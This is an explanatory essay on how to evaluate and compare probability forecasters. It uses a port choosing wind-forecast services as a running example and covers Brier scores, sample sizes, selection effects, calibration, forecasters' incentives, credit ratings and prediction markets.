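The port can't choose between the services by comparing their advertised Brier scores, because a score depends on the events as well as the forecaster. Merkle and Hartman describe a judge who states the base rate on every question. This judge scores 0.25 on events that happen half the time and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. A service that advertises a score of 0.06 on rare storms could therefore be worse than a judge with no skill, while one that scores 0.20 on evenly balanced questions does better than that judge. To compare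 the services, the port needs forecasts from both for the same days.

A fair comparison also needs forecasts made at the same time. Suppose one forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance in January and another gives 95% the day before the vote. If the candidate wins, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.0025, but the second forecaster had months of extra news. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) adjusts for this by comparing each forecast with the crowd's median when the forecast was made. If the median was 50% in January and 96% the day before the vote, the first forecaster beat the crowd by 0.09 and the second did slightly worse than it.

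Organisers can also score forecasts on every day a question is open. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a tournament in which a forecaster's score on a question was the average of these daily scores. For the days before a forecaster's first forecast, the organisers used the median score of the other forecasters in the same group, so forecasters gained little by waiting until the answer was nearly obvious.

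Comparing forecasts with a benchmark shows whether a run of large errors reflects a bad forecaster or a hard period. The Bank of England badly underestimated inflation in 2021 and 2022. Its staff attribute roughly half of the shortfall in the forecasts from late 2021 to energy price rises linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Bank now compares its forecasts with those of four models exposed to the same shocks. The simplest is a random walk, which predicts that inflation will stay at its last observed value. If the Bank's errors grow while the random walk's don't, an unusually difficult year is a poor explanation for them.

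Each benchmark model gets only the data that was available when the Bank made its forecast. Statistical offices revise their figures for years afterwards, so a model that used today's figures would have an unfair advantage.

Abiry and colleagues also warn that past performance may be a poor guide because the Bank changes its methods. It replaced its main model in 2011, and in 2019 and 2022 it changed how it projects oil and gas prices. A user who relies on a ten-year record should check how much of it comes from the forecaster's current method.

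Even when forecasters answer the same questions, their ranking can depend on which questions the organisers include. ForecastBench is a public benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with people's. In April 2026 its preliminary board used only questions about regularly updated data series, while its tournament board also used questions from prediction markets. Superforecasters ranked first overall on the tournament board and led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) argues that the preliminary board is therefore poor evidence that AI systems have caught up. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a reason to prefer the tournament board. A user should prefer the board whose questions are more like their own, which could well be the preliminary board for someone forecasting monthly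 sales.

### How many questions does it take?

Once the comparison is fair, the port can subtract one service's Brier score from the other's on each day and average the differences. Suppose one service is truly better by 0.02, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, because luck favours one service on some days and the other on others. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves an average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, n. For the true gap to be two standard errors from zero,

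0.02 = 2 × 0.15 / √n,

so √n is 15 and n is 225.

A common test for ruling out luck requires the observed gap to be at least two standard errors. With 225 questions, the gap is as likely to fall below that threshold as above it, because luck can shrink the gap as well as widen it. The port would need about 450 questions to have an 80% chance of passing the test.

| Independent questions | Chance that the worse forecaster scores better | Chance that the gap passes two standard errors |
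|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25% | 9% |
| 100 | 9% | 25% |
| 225 | 2% | 50% |
| 450 | 0.2% | 80% |

So the better forecaster usually has the better score after 100 questions, but the scores seldom prove that it is better. A user who has to pick one should pick the one with the better score. A user deciding whether to pay extra for that forecaster has reason to wait for stronger evidence.

The figure of 0.15 is a realistic assumption. *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023) compared the AI model GPT-4 with the median of a human crowd. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.18 for GPT-4 and 0.08 for the crowd. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the differences between them would have a standard deviation of about 0.16. The crowd's average score was better by 0.13, and about six independent questions would put a gap of that size two standard errors from zero. The result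 is not evidence about current AI systems, but it shows that large differences in skill can be detected with few questions.

The port can also estimate how much luck to expect before it knows any outcomes. Write p and q for the two forecasts and x for the outcome, 1 or 0. The difference in their Brier scores is

(p − x)² − (q − x)² = (p − q)(p + q − 2x).

Changing the outcome of a question from 0 to 1 changes the difference between two forecasters' scores by twice the gap between their forecasts, p and q. A quantity with only two possible values has a standard deviation of at most half the distance between them, so luck on one question contributes a standard deviation no larger than the gap between p and q. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses this limit to set a standard. If two forecasters typically differ by 10 percentage points, their average scores over 100 questions must differ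 by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation.

Many tournaments are decided by less than that. The author won a tournament on forecasting football matches by 0.002. In the two tournaments that used the Brier score, less than 0.01 separated first place from third.

The same formula shows why similar forecasters are hard to rank. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability and the other is always off by d. The expected gap between their average scores is d², but the gap on a single question varies by chance, with a standard deviation of up to d. It can therefore take up to 4/d² questions for the expected gap to reach two standard errors. That is up to 100 questions when the forecasts differ by 20 percentage points, 400 when they differ by 10, and 1,600 when they differ by 5.

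A commenter on *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* considered two forecasters predicting events that each have a true probability of 45%. One always says 45% and the other always says 55%. The worse forecaster gets the better score 24% of the time with 51 questions and 8% of the time with 201. The commenter wondered whether it matters who is better if 100 questions aren't enough to tell them apart. For many users it doesn't, because two forecasters that close will usually lead to the same choice. It does matter to a user whose threshold for acting is 50%, because these two forecasters would recommend opposite actions every time.

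People who run tournaments use a rougher rule of about 100 questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, written by a superforecaster, suggests about 100 unique questions, and the project that identified the first superforecasters took nine months to get through that many. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. This fits the table, because the top 2% should differ from ordinary forecasters by much more than 0.02. With 100 questions and a standard deviation of 0.15, a gap of 0.03 is two standard errors from zero.

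All these numbers assume that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. If two forecasters disagree about whether a war will spread, they will probably also disagree about oil prices, refugee numbers and sanctions, and one turn of events will make the same person right about all of them. Suppose 225 questions fall into 25 groups of nine, and the score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The 225 questions then contain only as much evidence as

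225 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 45

independent ones. The port has a milder version of this problem, since windy days come in spells. A full year of daily forecasts is weaker evidence than 365 separate tests.

### Why the best score is usually too good

The port might have twenty services to choose from instead of two. Suppose all twenty are equally skilled and have a true Brier score of 0.20, but luck moves each one's observed score by a standard error of 0.02, independently of the others. The best of twenty such scores will be about 1.87 standard errors better than the average, or

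0.20 − 1.87 × 0.02 ≈ 0.163.

The port hires that service and should expect it to score 0.20 the following year. The service was never better than the others and had only been lucky, so the worse score would not mean that its forecasting had declined.

The effect grows with the number of candidates. With 100 equally skilled services, the best score would average about 0.150, and with 1,000 it would average about 0.135. A platform with thousands of members will therefore have someone with an outstanding record, even if all the members are equally skilled.

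The problem remains even when skill differs. Suppose one of the twenty services is better, with a true score of 0.18, while the rest remain at 0.20. It ranks first only about 23% of the time. It beats any particular rival more often than not, but to rank first it has to beat all nineteen, including whichever was luckiest.

A user can correct for this by moving each score towards the average. If true scores vary across forecasters with a standard deviation of s, and luck adds a standard error of e, the part of a forecaster's lead that should last is

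s² / (s² + e²).

When s and e are both 0.02, half of a service's lead over the average is skill. A service that scored 0.15 against an average of 0.20 will then probably score about 0.175 next year, which is still a good reason to hire it. The user can estimate s from the observed scores, because their variance should be close to s² + e². If the scores of twenty services have a standard deviation of about 0.02, and luck alone would produce 0.02, there is no sign that any of the services is better than the rest.

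A simpler precaution is to choose the forecaster on one set of questions and judge it on another. The second score is free of the selection effect because the user didn't use it to choose the forecaster. But a service that picks its own test period can reintroduce the effect by showing only its best two years.

Real tournaments show lasting differences in accuracy between forecasters. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, which used two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, reports that people with a record of high accuracy tend to maintain it. It also suggests that statistical models identify skill better than simpler methods when they account for how long before the outcome each person made their forecasts. So a long record is worth considering, provided the user expects the winner's next score to be somewhat worse than the winning score.

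### Why calibration is not enough

Good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster is useful, though forecasting services often present a calibration chart as proof of quality. Anyone who knows the base rate can be calibrated by repeating it every day, as in the earlier example of the 30% rain forecast. DeGroot and Fienberg call such a forecaster "well-calibrated but clearly useless" in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983).

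Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that, by choosing forecasts partly at random, a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of events without knowing what causes them or even their base rate.

A hypothetical opponent who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method shows why randomness matters. If the method is a fixed rule, the opponent can keep it dry whenever the rule gives more than a 50% chance of rain and make it rain otherwise, so every forecast will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster chooses partly at random, the opponent can't know the forecast in advance.

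Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that this is enough. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. The forecaster's loss is the squared gap between each stated probability and how often it rained after that forecast, averaged over all the days. Suppose the opponent had to reveal its strategy, which might itself be random. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day, announce it to the nearest 1%, and end up calibrated. The minimax theorem, which covers games of this kind, implies that the forecaster can do just as well without seeing the opponent's strategy, by choosing forecasts at random in the right way. So some random method keeps the loss low whatever the weather.

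A stricter test won't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra describe a result by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that reach a verdict after a finite number of forecasts and almost always pass someone who states the true probabilities. A forecaster with no knowledge can pass any such test with high probability, whatever the sequence of outcomes. In a one-day test, for example, almost any forecast could be the true probability, so the test has to pass nearly everyone to avoid failing someone who states the true one.

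These results show what is possible, but few commercial forecasters are likely to be using such methods. Passing a test without any knowledge may also be very hard in practice. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do quickly. The more common danger is a service that keeps its forecasts close to the base rate and advertises its calibration chart.

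Calibration does have some value for the user. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that it is equivalent to having no regret about how one responded to the forecasts. If the port secures its cranes whenever the forecast exceeds 10%, and the forecasts are calibrated, it will never find that it would have done better to leave the cranes alone on all the 30% days.

Two perfectly calibrated forecasters can have different Brier scores, as an example in Foster and Hart (2023) shows. In the example, it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The refinement score is the Brier score the forecaster would have had if every stated probability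 had matched how often the event followed. Both forecasters have a calibration score of 0, so the second forecaster's 0.25 comes entirely from refinement.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing expertise with the Brier score instead of the calibration score. They also show that a user can correct poor calibration without losing the forecaster's expertise. Whenever the service forecasts 60%, the port replaces that number with the share of earlier 60% days that had dangerous wind. Over a long series, the port's Brier score will be no worse than the service's refinement score.

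A service that exaggerates but separates windy days from calm ones is therefore more useful to the port than a calibrated one that can't tell them apart. But correcting the exaggeration takes data. If the service has forecast 60% on only 20 days, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 11 points, and the port may do better to use the original forecast.

### What a comparison with another forecaster adds

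Sandroni's result concerns tests of a single forecaster. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that when a user compares two forecasters and one of them is well informed, a simple test can identify that one within a fixed number of periods, to whatever degree of certainty the user wants. The user doesn't have to know anything about the subject of the forecasts.

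Their test works like a reputation that rises when a forecaster gives a high probability to what happens. Suppose an informed forecaster gives either 80% or 20% each day, and another always gives 50%. Over 20 days, the outcome that the informed forecaster considers more likely happens 16 times. Each of those days multiplies the odds in that forecaster's favour by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each of the other four multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The total is

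1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 47.

If the user initially thought each forecaster was equally likely to be the informed one, the odds are now 47 to 1. Twenty days are enough here because the forecasts are 30 points apart.

An ignorant forecaster can prepare for a known test but not for a comparison with a rival whose forecasts are unknown. Foster and Vohra point out that the comparison no longer protects the user if the ignorant forecaster knows both the rival's method and how the user will compare the two forecasters, because the comparison is then another known test. A user should therefore collect the forecasts privately, before either forecaster can see the other's.

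Another comparative test, by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, checks whether each forecaster is still calibrated once the user accounts for the other's forecasts. In the example with rain every other day, the forecaster who always says 50% seems calibrated when judged alone. But it always rains on the days when the rival says 100% and never rains on the days when the rival says 0%, so the 50% forecasts fail on both sets of days. The port could run this test in a spreadsheet by sorting one service's forecasts according to the other's.

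Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni considered a test that compares forecasters and is meant to identify one who knows the truth. If none of the forecasters knows it, they can still pass by making false forecasts, even without coordinating. Beating a rival is therefore evidence that a forecaster is better than that rival, but a user also needs a benchmark, such as the base rate, to judge whether either is any good.

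### When the better score belongs to the wrong forecaster

Suppose the port has a long enough record to be confident about both services, and both are calibrated. It may still make a mistake by choosing the one with the better Brier score. Dangerous wind arrives on 20 of 100 days.

- Service A says 80% on 10 days, and wind arrives on 8 of them. It says 13.3% on the other 90, and wind arrives on 12.
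- Service B says 0% on 40 days, and wind arrives on none of them. It says 33.3% on the other 60, and wind arrives on 20.

A's Brier score is 0.120 and B's is 0.133. Always forecasting the base rate of 20% would have scored 0.160, so both services did better than the base rate, and A did better than B.

Now suppose wind on an unprotected day costs the port 1 unit and securing the cranes prevents all the damage. If securing them costs 0.1 units a day, the port's threshold is 10%. Both of A's forecasts are above that, so a port that uses A secures its cranes every day and pays 10 units. A port that uses B secures them only on the 60 days with a forecast of 33.3%, so it pays 6 units. It suffers no damage, because wind never arrives on the other 40 days.

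If securing the cranes costs 0.6 units, the threshold is 60%. With A, the port spends 6 units securing them on 10 days and suffers 12 units of damage on the other days, for a total of 18. B never gives a probability above 60%, so with B the port never secures its cranes and suffers 20 units of damage.

| Threshold | Cost using A | Cost using B | Cost using the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 10 |
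| 20% | 14 | 12 | 20 |
| 30% | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| 60% | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

B is better for thresholds below 24%, and A is better for thresholds between 24% and 80%. Above 80%, the port would never act on either service's forecasts. A has the better Brier score because the score averages over thresholds from 0 to 100%, and A is better over more of that range. For a port with a threshold of 10%, A is no more useful than the base rate.

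This conflict can't arise when one forecaster is what DeGroot and Fienberg call "sufficient" for the other. This means that someone could reproduce the second forecaster's forecasts, with the same relation to the outcomes, by merging the first forecaster's numbers or adding noise to them, without looking at the weather. Suppose service C says 0% on the same 40 days as B, but divides the other 60 into 10 days at 100%, when wind always arrives, and 50 days at 20%, when it arrives on 10. Changing every 100% and 20% in C's forecasts to 33.3% produces B's forecasts. C is therefore sufficient for B, and no user has a reason to prefer B, whatever their threshold.

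Nobody can produce either service's forecasts from the other's in this way, because each set contains information that the other lacks. A gives 13.3% on many of the days that B rules out, and nothing in A's forecasts identifies those days. B never singles out the ten most dangerous days, as A does.

DeGroot and Fienberg also give a way to check sufficiency for calibrated forecasters. For a given threshold, take each forecast below it, multiply the distance to the threshold by the share of days with that forecast, and add up the results. One forecaster is sufficient for another if its total is at least as large at every threshold. In the port's case, this total is what the forecasts save per day compared with securing the cranes every day. At a threshold of 60%, A's total is

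(0.60 − 0.133) × 0.9 = 0.42,

or 42 units over 100 days, and the port pays 18 instead of 60. B's total is 0.40. At a threshold of 10%, A's total is zero and B's is 0.04, so neither is sufficient for the other.

If one calibrated forecaster is sufficient for another, every proper scoring rule ranks the first at least as high as the second. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the idea to events with more than two possible outcomes. If neither forecaster is sufficient for the other, proper scoring rules can disagree, and neither forecaster is better in general. Foster and Hart note that every decision creates its own proper scoring rule, in which the score is the cost of acting on the forecast. The costs in the table are scores of this kind.

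A user who has both records and knows their threshold can therefore repeat the port's calculation by marking the days on which each forecast would have led to action and adding up the costs. This uses less of the evidence, because the two services differ in cost only on days when their forecasts fall on opposite sides of the threshold. At a 10% threshold, that is 40 days out of 100. B's advantage also depends on all 40 of those days having been calm. If the true risk of wind on such days were 7%, all 40 would be calm about one time in twenty, and B would save the port about 1 unit on average instead of 4.

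With a short record, the Brier score is probably the safer way to compare forecasters, unless acting on their forecasts at the user's threshold would have led to very different losses. With a long record, the user should compare those losses instead.

### Experts or skilled generalists?

When users have no scores to compare, they often choose by type of forecaster. One popular claim is that talented amateurs predict world events better than professionals, even those with access to secrets. In a widely repeated version of this claim, the best amateurs in a government tournament beat American intelligence analysts by 30%.

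IFP traced this claim to an unpublished study that reported a gap of 35%. But the study combined the two groups' forecasts differently. It weighted the amateurs by their past performance, while the analysts traded in a market that gave more influence to whoever felt most confident at the time. When the reviewers compared the groups fairly, the amateurs' advantage fell to 10% and was not statistically significant. Most of the original gap may therefore have come from the method of combining forecasts rather than from the forecasters.

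The reviewers behind that essay had reached a similar view a year earlier. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech and Yagudin (2022) found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the general public and simple models, but surprisingly little evidence that they beat experts. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that most of the research cited didn't include superforecasters. He has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair, and it means much of this research can't settle how superforecasters compare with experts. He also thought users should combine the two groups.

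According to IFP, a larger project during the COVID-19 pandemic compared experts with experienced forecasters on 217 questions about infectious diseases. The experienced forecasters were 3% better than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. The experts had all volunteered to forecast, so they may have been better at it than most of their colleagues, in which case the result understates the forecasters' advantage over experts in general.

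In a newer comparison, superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally well overall. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions that resolved by the middle of 2025.

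Thirty-eight questions are too few to rule out a modest difference. If the gap between the groups varied from question to question as much as in the wind example, the standard error would be about 0.024, so a true gap would have to be about 0.05 to be two standard errors from zero. Several questions also probably depended on the same events, which would weaken the evidence further. The organisers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, so superforecasters and experts may have learned from each other before giving their final answers. The result is good evidence against a very large advantage for either group, at least on near-term questions. The tournament's forecasts for later decades can't yet be scored.

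A single event can make either experts or forecasting platforms look better. According to the IFP essay, American intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable in early December 2021, and later very high, while Metaculus users didn't put it above 50% until mid-February. But one of the earliest warnings about COVID-19 came from an anonymous Metaculus user, when many public health experts were playing down the risk. American intelligence probably did better in the first case because it had access to secret reports, rather than because experts are better forecasters in general. Neither case helps a company much in deciding whether to trust an economist or a superforecaster about next year's interest rates.

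The average difference between experts and superforecasters seems small, and some members of each group are much better than others. So a person's own record on similar questions matters more than which group they belong to. Users can look up that record for many superforecasters but for few experts, who usually build their reputations on publications and posts. Leech and Yagudin point out in the IFP essay that this can be a reason to consult forecasters even in a field where the best expert would beat them. Users who can't tell which expert is best are choosing between a forecaster with a proven record and an average expert.

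## How do forecasters' incentives affect the numbers?

A forecaster with an excellent record may still publish a number they don't believe. A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy only when they have nothing else to gain from the number.

Suppose a consultant thinks a proposed rail line has a 30% chance of covering its running costs. The consultant's fee is €10,000 minus €20,000 times the forecast's Brier score. Forecasting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21 and an expected fee of €5,800. Forecasting 60% gives an expected score of 0.30 and an expected fee of €4,000, so exaggerating costs the consultant €1,800. But if the funding body approves only lines with at least a 60% chance, and an approved line would bring the consultant €50,000 of design work, the consultant earns more by exaggerating. Most clients never score their forecasters, so exaggerating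 usually costs forecasters even less.

### Pleasing an employer, a client or a party

Share analysts, who forecast companies' earnings, face a problem like the consultant's. Hong and Kubik's *Analyzing the Analysts* compared analysts' forecasts with their later job moves. Accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a high-status brokerage, but among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus tended to do better. Accuracy mattered less and optimism more when the analyst's firm had underwritten the shares, meaning it had helped the company sell them to investors.

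Some analysts may also be trying to impress a future employer. In *Career concerns of banking analysts*, Horton, Wu and Serafeim found that analysts' first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic for a bank that might hire them, and their last was relatively pessimistic. A high early forecast makes the bank look good, and a low late one is easy for it to beat. The same analysts didn't do this for banks that were unlikely to hire them. The pattern became stronger after the Global Settlement, a 2003 agreement between American regulators and investment banks that aimed to stop the banks' other business from influencing their research.

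A user can subtract a steady bias, but these forecasts are too high at some times of year and too low at others. Their average error could be close to zero even if the forecasters never gave their honest estimates.

Forecasters may also favour a political party. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025) quotes research by Benjamin Kay, Aeimit Lakdawala and Jane Ryngaert on economists in a Wall Street Journal survey. Under Republican presidents, Republican-affiliated economists forecast growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic-affiliated ones did, and were less accurate than they were under Democratic presidents. Their forecasts of inflation and unemployment showed no such bias. Someone deliberately promoting a president would have as much reason to forecast low unemployment as high growth, so the bias looks more like sincere optimism.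 Paying forecasters for accuracy discourages deliberate distortion, but does much less to correct mistakes they don't know they are making.

### Why forecasters stay close to the consensus

Economists say forecasters are herding when they move their numbers towards everyone else's. The usual explanation is that a forecaster who is wrong looks less incompetent if everyone else was wrong too, because they can all blame an unpredictable year.

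Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that a company's earnings will beat the consensus forecast. Publishing the consensus carries a 2% risk of losing their job if it is right and 4% if it is wrong. Publishing a higher forecast carries a 1% risk if it is right and 15% if it is wrong. Overall, the risk is 3.2% for the consensus and 6.6% for the higher forecast, so the analyst publishes the consensus even though they think it is probably too low.

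Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced share analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold forecasts, even after allowing for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to forecast early, and revised more often, as we would expect from people who wait to see what others say. The study doesn't show what any analyst privately believed, so some of them may have stayed near the consensus simply because they knew less.

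Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had more experience, a better record or a larger employer. Job security or ability could explain this. Either way, a user of forecasts has more reason to take notice when an experienced analyst with a good record departs from the consensus than when ten junior analysts agree with it.

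### Why some forecasters stand out on purpose

Other forecasters gain by differing from their peers. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) describes a market in which regular users monitor forecasters closely, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time.

Suppose ten economists all believe that growth has a 20% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 2% and a 30% chance of being 3%. The economist with the closest forecast wins all the new customers, and economists who tie share them equally. If everyone says 2%, each gets a tenth of the customers. But an economist who switched to 3% would win all of them 30% of the time, so people start to switch. They stop when two economists say 1%, five say 2% and three say 3%. Each then expects a tenth of the customers, and nobody can gain by changing.

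These economists all hold the same beliefs, but half of them publish a number they think is probably wrong. The range of their forecasts therefore looks like disagreement when there is none. Last year's winner also knows no more than the others, so customers who follow the winner learn nothing and give every forecaster a reason to distort their forecasts.

To test whether incentives affect forecasts, Laster and colleagues grouped twenty years of Blue Chip forecasts of American growth by the forecaster's type of employer. Economists at banks and industrial companies, which have good reason to want accuracy, stayed closest to the consensus, while those whose pay depended most on publicity were furthest from it. Mitchell and Pearce found similar evidence in a Wall Street Journal panel's forecasts of interest rates and exchange rates, where independent forecasters seemed to make more radical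 predictions than those at financial institutions. Neither pattern proves that anyone was acting strategically, because people with unusual opinions may prefer to work for themselves.

Forecasts can also look odd for reasons unrelated to pay. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that individual forecasters tend to revise their numbers too much, and that people who don't call themselves professionals, and presumably have little publicity to gain, do it too. Eva and Winkler (2023) report in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* that correcting for many of the biases measured in economic surveys would not have improved later forecasts. An average bias in interest-rate forecasts was one of the exceptions. Anyone planning to correct a source for a known bias should therefore first test the correction on forecasts that weren't used to find the bias.

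### Governments that use outside numbers

A finance minister gains from a high growth forecast because it makes more spending look affordable. The Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, budget balances were worse than forecast by about 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was larger in booms and larger still in euro countries, although they have rules that limit deficits. This makes sense if a minister can meet a limit on the planned deficit by forecasting more growth, which is easier than cutting spending.

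Because Canada had missed its deficit targets for years, the government stopped basing its budgets on its own officials' growth forecasts. From 1994, under the finance minister Paul Martin, it used an average of private-sector forecasts and added a margin for bad luck. The finance department chooses which economists to survey, but it surveys about a dozen, so it can't easily control the average. The economists gain little from a rosy budget, but they also lose little if they are wrong, since taxpayers bear the error.

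Canada's federal budget was in surplus from 1997–98 to 2007–08. Much of this was due to spending cuts and a strong American economy, so the surpluses are weak evidence that the forecasting method worked. The surpluses also kept exceeding the government's projections, and critics accused the government of hiding money from Parliament. Private economists forecast the economy, but officials turned those forecasts into revenue projections and decided how much caution to add. Outside forecasts also didn't prevent large errors. In November 2008 the government still planned a small surplus for the following year, but it ran a deficit of about C$56 billion. Part of the deficit came from new spending to fight the recession, but the private forecasters had also badly underestimated the slump.

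Chile uses outside experts to forecast the copper price for its budget. The government depends heavily on copper revenue, and when the price is high, ministers are tempted to assume it will stay high. Under a rule adopted at the start of the 2000s, the government bases its budget on what revenue would be if the copper price and the country's economic output were at normal levels. A panel of experts estimates the average copper price over the next ten years, and the finance ministry drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. A second panel provides estimates for calculating trend output, which is what the economy would produce in a normal year.

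In Chile, the ministry appoints the panellists who forecast the copper price for the budget. They don't spend the money, and the public bears the consequences of their errors. In 2007 copper sold for over $3 a pound, while the budget assumed about $1.20. The government saved most of the difference, ran a surplus of around 8% of GDP, and had money to spend in the 2009 recession. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not overoptimistic, even in booms.

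The panel had not forecast the copper price well, since the price stayed far above $1.20 for years. But it erred on the side of caution, which suited a government whose worst mistake would have been to spend temporary income. The panels had no authority to decide how much Chile should save, however. Governments cut the target surplus from 1% of GDP to 0.5% and then to zero, and in most years of the following decade they spent more than normal revenue would cover.

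### When the seller chooses the forecaster

Canada and Chile gave the job of forecasting to people who gained little from a high number. Before 2008, credit rating agencies could win business by giving favourable ratings. A credit rating is a forecast of sorts, because it ranks a bond by how likely investors are to get their money back. Since the 1970s, the companies and banks that issue bonds have paid for most ratings. They could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the agency that gave the most favourable one.

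Selecting the most favourable rating produces bias even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent, unbiased errors of the same typical size, the most favourable of their ratings will be too favourable by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. The port faced the same problem with its twenty wind services, but here the seller makes the selection and the buyer may never hear about the other two ratings.

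Investors couldn't simply ignore the ratings, because American regulators had written them into rules. Ratings helped determine how much capital a bank or broker needed and which bonds a money-market fund could hold. A fund manager who doubted a bond's AAA rating might still want the rating to satisfy the regulator.

According to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. The agencies had also made an honest mistake, since their models relied on data from decades when house prices had not fallen nationwide. Investors bore the first losses, and taxpayers bore some too when governments rescued banks. The agencies paid much later, with Standard & Poor's settling government claims for about $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's for $864 million in 2017.

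The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. But issuers still pay for most ratings, so the conflict of interest remains.

Traffic forecasts for transport projects have a similar problem. The body that wants to build a line usually chooses the forecaster, and nobody can check the forecast until the line is built and passengers and taxpayers are paying for it. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and two colleagues compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 projects in 14 countries. Rail forecasts were too high by an average of 106%, and nine out of ten were too high. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but the errors were much more evenly split between too high and too low.

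Flyvbjerg attributes much of the error in rail forecasts to deliberate misrepresentation, since rail promoters compete for public money and a high forecast helps them win it. He argues that if forecasters were only ignorant, their forecasts should be too high in some cases and too low in others, and the errors should shrink as they learn.

The economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed that selection could produce such errors without any dishonesty. Suppose ten proposed lines would each carry 10,000 passengers a day. Honest but poor forecasters predict 15,000 for five of them and 5,000 for the rest, and the government builds every line with a forecast above 12,000. Each of the five completed lines carries 5,000 fewer passengers a day than forecast, although the ten forecasts were right on average. Nobody can count passengers on the lines the government rejected, so it is hard to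 tell whether dishonesty or selection caused the errors. A funding body should discount the forecast in either case, but replacing dishonest forecasters with honest ones would help only if Flyvbjerg is right that dishonesty is the cause.

Private investment doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Investors in Brisbane's Clem7 toll tunnel, which opened in 2010, relied on a forecast that was more than twice the actual traffic. The tunnel's operator collapsed within a year. The engineering firm AECOM, whose Australian arm had made the forecast, later paid about A$280 million to settle claims. A forecaster who could lose that much has a reason to be careful, but any such loss comes years after the contract.

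### Are prediction markets any safer?

Traders in a prediction market lose money by backing numbers they don't believe, which removes many of these incentives. The protection is weak when few people trade, because a small bet can move the price and nobody may bother to correct it. In an experiment published in 2025, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money. The effects on prices faded but were still visible 60 days later. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders. Traders should correct prices more quickly when real money is at stake, although a campaign that wants its candidate to look like the favourite can also afford larger bets.

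Trading volume can overstate how busy a market is, because some people trade with themselves or with partners. Researchers at Columbia University estimated in late 2025 that this practice, called wash trading, made up about a quarter of all past trading on Polymarket, one of the largest sites.

Inside information makes prices more accurate but drives away people who expect to lose to insiders. Shortly before American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, an anonymous Polymarket trader bet that he would lose power in Venezuela and made about $400,000. Some insiders can also decide the outcome. In October 2025 the chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, ended a call with investors by reciting words that people had bet he would say. The sums were small, but when one person controls the outcome, the market price is a poor guide for anyone else.

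### Do users want accurate forecasts?

Armstrong (1980) argued in *The Seer-Sucker Theory* that customers don't care mainly about accuracy. However strong the evidence against seers, he wrote, "suckers will pay for the existence of seers." If so, forecasters have more reason to distort their numbers.

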